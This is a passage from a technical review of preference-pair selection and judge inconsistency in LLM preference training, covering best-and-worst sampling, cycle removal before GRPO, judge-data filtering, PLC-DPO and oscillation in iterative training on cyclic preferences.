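With five candidates, missing the best response does more harm because the responses lie further apart in the ranking. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 SD above the mean and the second best 0.50 SD. Xiao and colleagues kept the rejected response at 1 SD below the mean and moved the chosen one from 1 SD above the mean to the mean. The win rate fell from 43.7% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B instruct and from 29.6% to 23.7% for Mistral-7B instruct. The base models changed less, and one improved slightly. Xiao and colleagues didn't test the exact positions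 of the best and second best of five, but choosing the second best would move the chosen response about two thirds as far.

Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones, which they use to approximate the position 2 SD below the mean. In a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 SD below the mean, closer to the 1 SD position, which also worked fairly well. With 400 samples from Llama-3-8B instruct, their rule reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of the 400 with the worst.

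A developer with only five candidates can therefore reject the worst without encountering the problem of extreme responses. Rejecting the loser of the first comparison, which is already in the log, would take no extra comparisons, but that response is on average only 0.56 SD below the mean. With the chosen response 1 SD above the mean, moving the rejected one from 1 SD below the mean to the mean itself lowered win rates by 2.7 to 7.7 points for three of the four models. Finding both the best and worst responses takes six comparisons, compared with four for the best alone, and these results suggest that the extra two are usually worth making.

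### Removing cycles before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues, who treat cycles mainly as random errors, tried removing them from the verdicts before training. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need preference pairs. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, gives each a reward, and makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Their method computes the rewards in four steps:

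1. The judge compares every pair in the group. Ties are left out.
2. An algorithm arranges the responses in order. It moves any response without losses to the front and any response without wins to the back. If there are none, it places the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses next. It then repeats this with the remaining responses.
3. The method discards every verdict that contradicts the order.
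4. Each response's reward is its number of wins minus its number of losses among the verdicts that remain. GRPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers E to A. A and B then both have a surplus of 2, so plain win rates can't separate them. If the algorithm places A first, it discards E's win, and A's reward rises to 3 while B's stays at 2. But because the surpluses are equal, the algorithm could instead place B first. It would then also discard A's correct win over B, so the method can remove correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

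Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and GPT-4.1 judged the results on a newer version of Arena-Hard. The table gives the average and standard deviation of five runs:

| Source of the rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rates, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Random verdicts in cycles removed | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Random verdicts in cycles reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
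| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

Five runs are enough to show that training with their method helped, but too few to show that removing cycles did. The 1.3-point difference from plain win rates has a standard error of about 0.7, so the 95% confidence interval is −0.2 to 2.8 points. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about a dozen runs per method.

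The HodgeRank result is another reason for caution. HodgeRank uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match the verdicts. When the judge has compared every pair, each score is the response's wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. GRPO's last step rescales the rewards, so HodgeRank and win rates should lead to the same training signal if a tie counts as half a win. But their results differ by 0.9 points. Unless the treatment of ties explains this difference, it is noise, and it is more than twice the gap between HodgeRank and the cycle-removal method.

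Tests with four different judge prompts are more favourable to cycle removal, which beat win rates with all four, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average advantage was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.9 if all the runs were independent. But Liu and colleagues say the main experiment used one of these prompts, and cycle removal scored 52.9 there and 51.8 in these tests with the same prompt. That 1.1-point difference is about as large as the average advantage, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

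A large benefit would also be surprising, because the method changes rewards only on prompts with a cycle, and the judge produced cycles on 6.7% of sets of four responses with that judge prompt. The method has more to correct in larger groups, but it can't correct anything in the log of iterative pairwise ranking, because that log never contains a cycle.

In the same paper, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training, 48.8 after DPO on the best and worst of 16 responses, and 52.5 after reinforcement learning with cycle removal. The two training methods differ in many other ways, so the gap between them doesn't show that removing cycles helped.

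### Filtering the data that trains judges

Inconsistent verdicts can also carry over to new judges, because developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a large one. Yu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Max to compare responses from 14 models, presenting every pair in both orders, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the results.

Within each non-transitive group (responses linked in a loop by wins and ties), the filter ranks responses by number of wins and treats equal numbers as a tie. It keeps only the training examples that agree with this ranking, about 80% of the total.

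The filter reduced the share of responses in non-transitive groups from 64.3% to 50.5%, averaged over five training sets and five test sets. Yu and colleagues also removed a random 20% of the examples to check whether the improvement came from using less data, and it did not. When they tested each judge on the same type of questions it had trained on, the share averaged 59.9% with all the data, 60.1% after random removal and 46.7% after filtering.

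The filter made the judges much more consistent, but their agreement with human raters rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Qwen2.5-Max itself reached 68.9%. With about 2,500 human labels, a 0.6-point increase is within sampling error, although none of the five judges got worse.

Part of the improvement may come from less position bias rather than fewer cycles, since verdicts that change when the responses swap order can also make a group non-transitive. The filter drops at least one of the two conflicting examples for each pair with such verdicts, so the small judge trains on fewer contradictory labels. Yu and colleagues didn't train a chat model with the filtered judges, so they didn't test whether the added consistency leads to better preference pairs.

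### Correcting pairs during training

A developer can also try to detect bad pairs after selection. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) modifies DPO to treat each pair as a mixture of three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It uses the model being trained to estimate how likely each case is. If the model favours the chosen response more strongly than it does in most pairs, the label is probably right. If it favours the rejected response, the label may be reversed. If the margin by which it favours the chosen response is close to the running average, that suggests a tie.

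These judgements set the weights of three losses: the ordinary DPO loss, the same loss with the labels swapped, and a loss that is smallest when the model favours neither response. Because an untrained model provides no useful evidence, the method starts with ordinary DPO and phases in the corrections later, mostly on pairs where one case clearly dominates.

Models trained this way beat models trained with plain DPO 60.5% of the time, averaged over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The benefit varied a lot. Qwen2.5-7B won more than 58% of comparisons on all seven benchmarks in the main results, but Qwen2.5-1.5B won only 42.5% on MT-Bench. The benefit also depended on the judge. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate was 76.9% in the main results and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

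This approach suits scattered errors, which conflict with what the model learns from the other pairs, better than consistent ones. If the judge always prefers longer responses, the model soon does too, and the reversed labels then look correct. A correct label may also look reversed if the model misunderstands the prompt. Cho and colleagues checked for such self-confirmation and report that the method was stable, but a strongly biased judge would still need fixing at the selection stage.

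### Repeated training on cyclic preferences

A preference cycle does limited harm in a single round of training. If A over B, B over C and C over A appear equally often, each response is made more likely by one pair and less likely by another, so the effects cancel. They no longer cancel when the developer samples new responses from the trained model and repeats the process.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 80% of comparisons, and the model currently writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against a random sample from this model, C wins 57.5% of comparisons, A 50% and B 42.5%. C does best because it usually beats A, the most common response. Training therefore makes C more common, which helps B, and as B becomes more common, A does better. The model can keep cycling through the three responses without settling on a stable mixture.

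Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out when this happens. They mainly analysed IPO, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, and found the same kinds of behaviour for DPO. For a symmetric cycle of three responses, training fails to settle near the even mixture if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\gamma^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

Here a is how far each favoured response's win probability exceeds 50%, so a = 0.3 in the example. The strength of each update is γ (the paper writes β, but it works in the opposite direction to DPO's β). λ is the share of comparisons sampled from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed source. α measures how closely the reference model follows the current one, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference replaced every round.

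When a = 0.3, α = 0.9 and all samples come from the current model, the oscillation starts once γ exceeds about 2.5. Taking half the samples from a fixed source doubles this limit to about 5. If the developer completely replaces the reference model in every round, training is unstable however small the updates are.

Chen, He and colleagues also simulated the process on sets of four responses with human ratings. For each pair, they drew one quality at random, such as helpfulness, and used the ratings on it to set each response's probability of winning. This produced 118 sets with cyclic preferences. Oscillations were common in these sets when updates were strong or the reference followed the model closely. The simulations track probabilities over four fixed responses and don't train a language model, which can write new responses and learns from many prompts at once.

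Transitive preferences avoid the oscillation but can reduce the variety of the model's responses. If A beats every rival at least as clearly as B does, B at least as clearly as C, and so on, repeated training concentrates the model on A. If the reference model is replaced in every round, the probability of all other responses approaches zero. The candidates for later rounds would then be nearly identical, and even a perfectly consistent judge would return mostly ties. Keeping a fixed reference model, making smaller updates and using fewer samples from the current model all reduce both the oscillation and the loss of variety. They also slow progress and lose some of the advantage of fresh samples that Kim and colleagues found.
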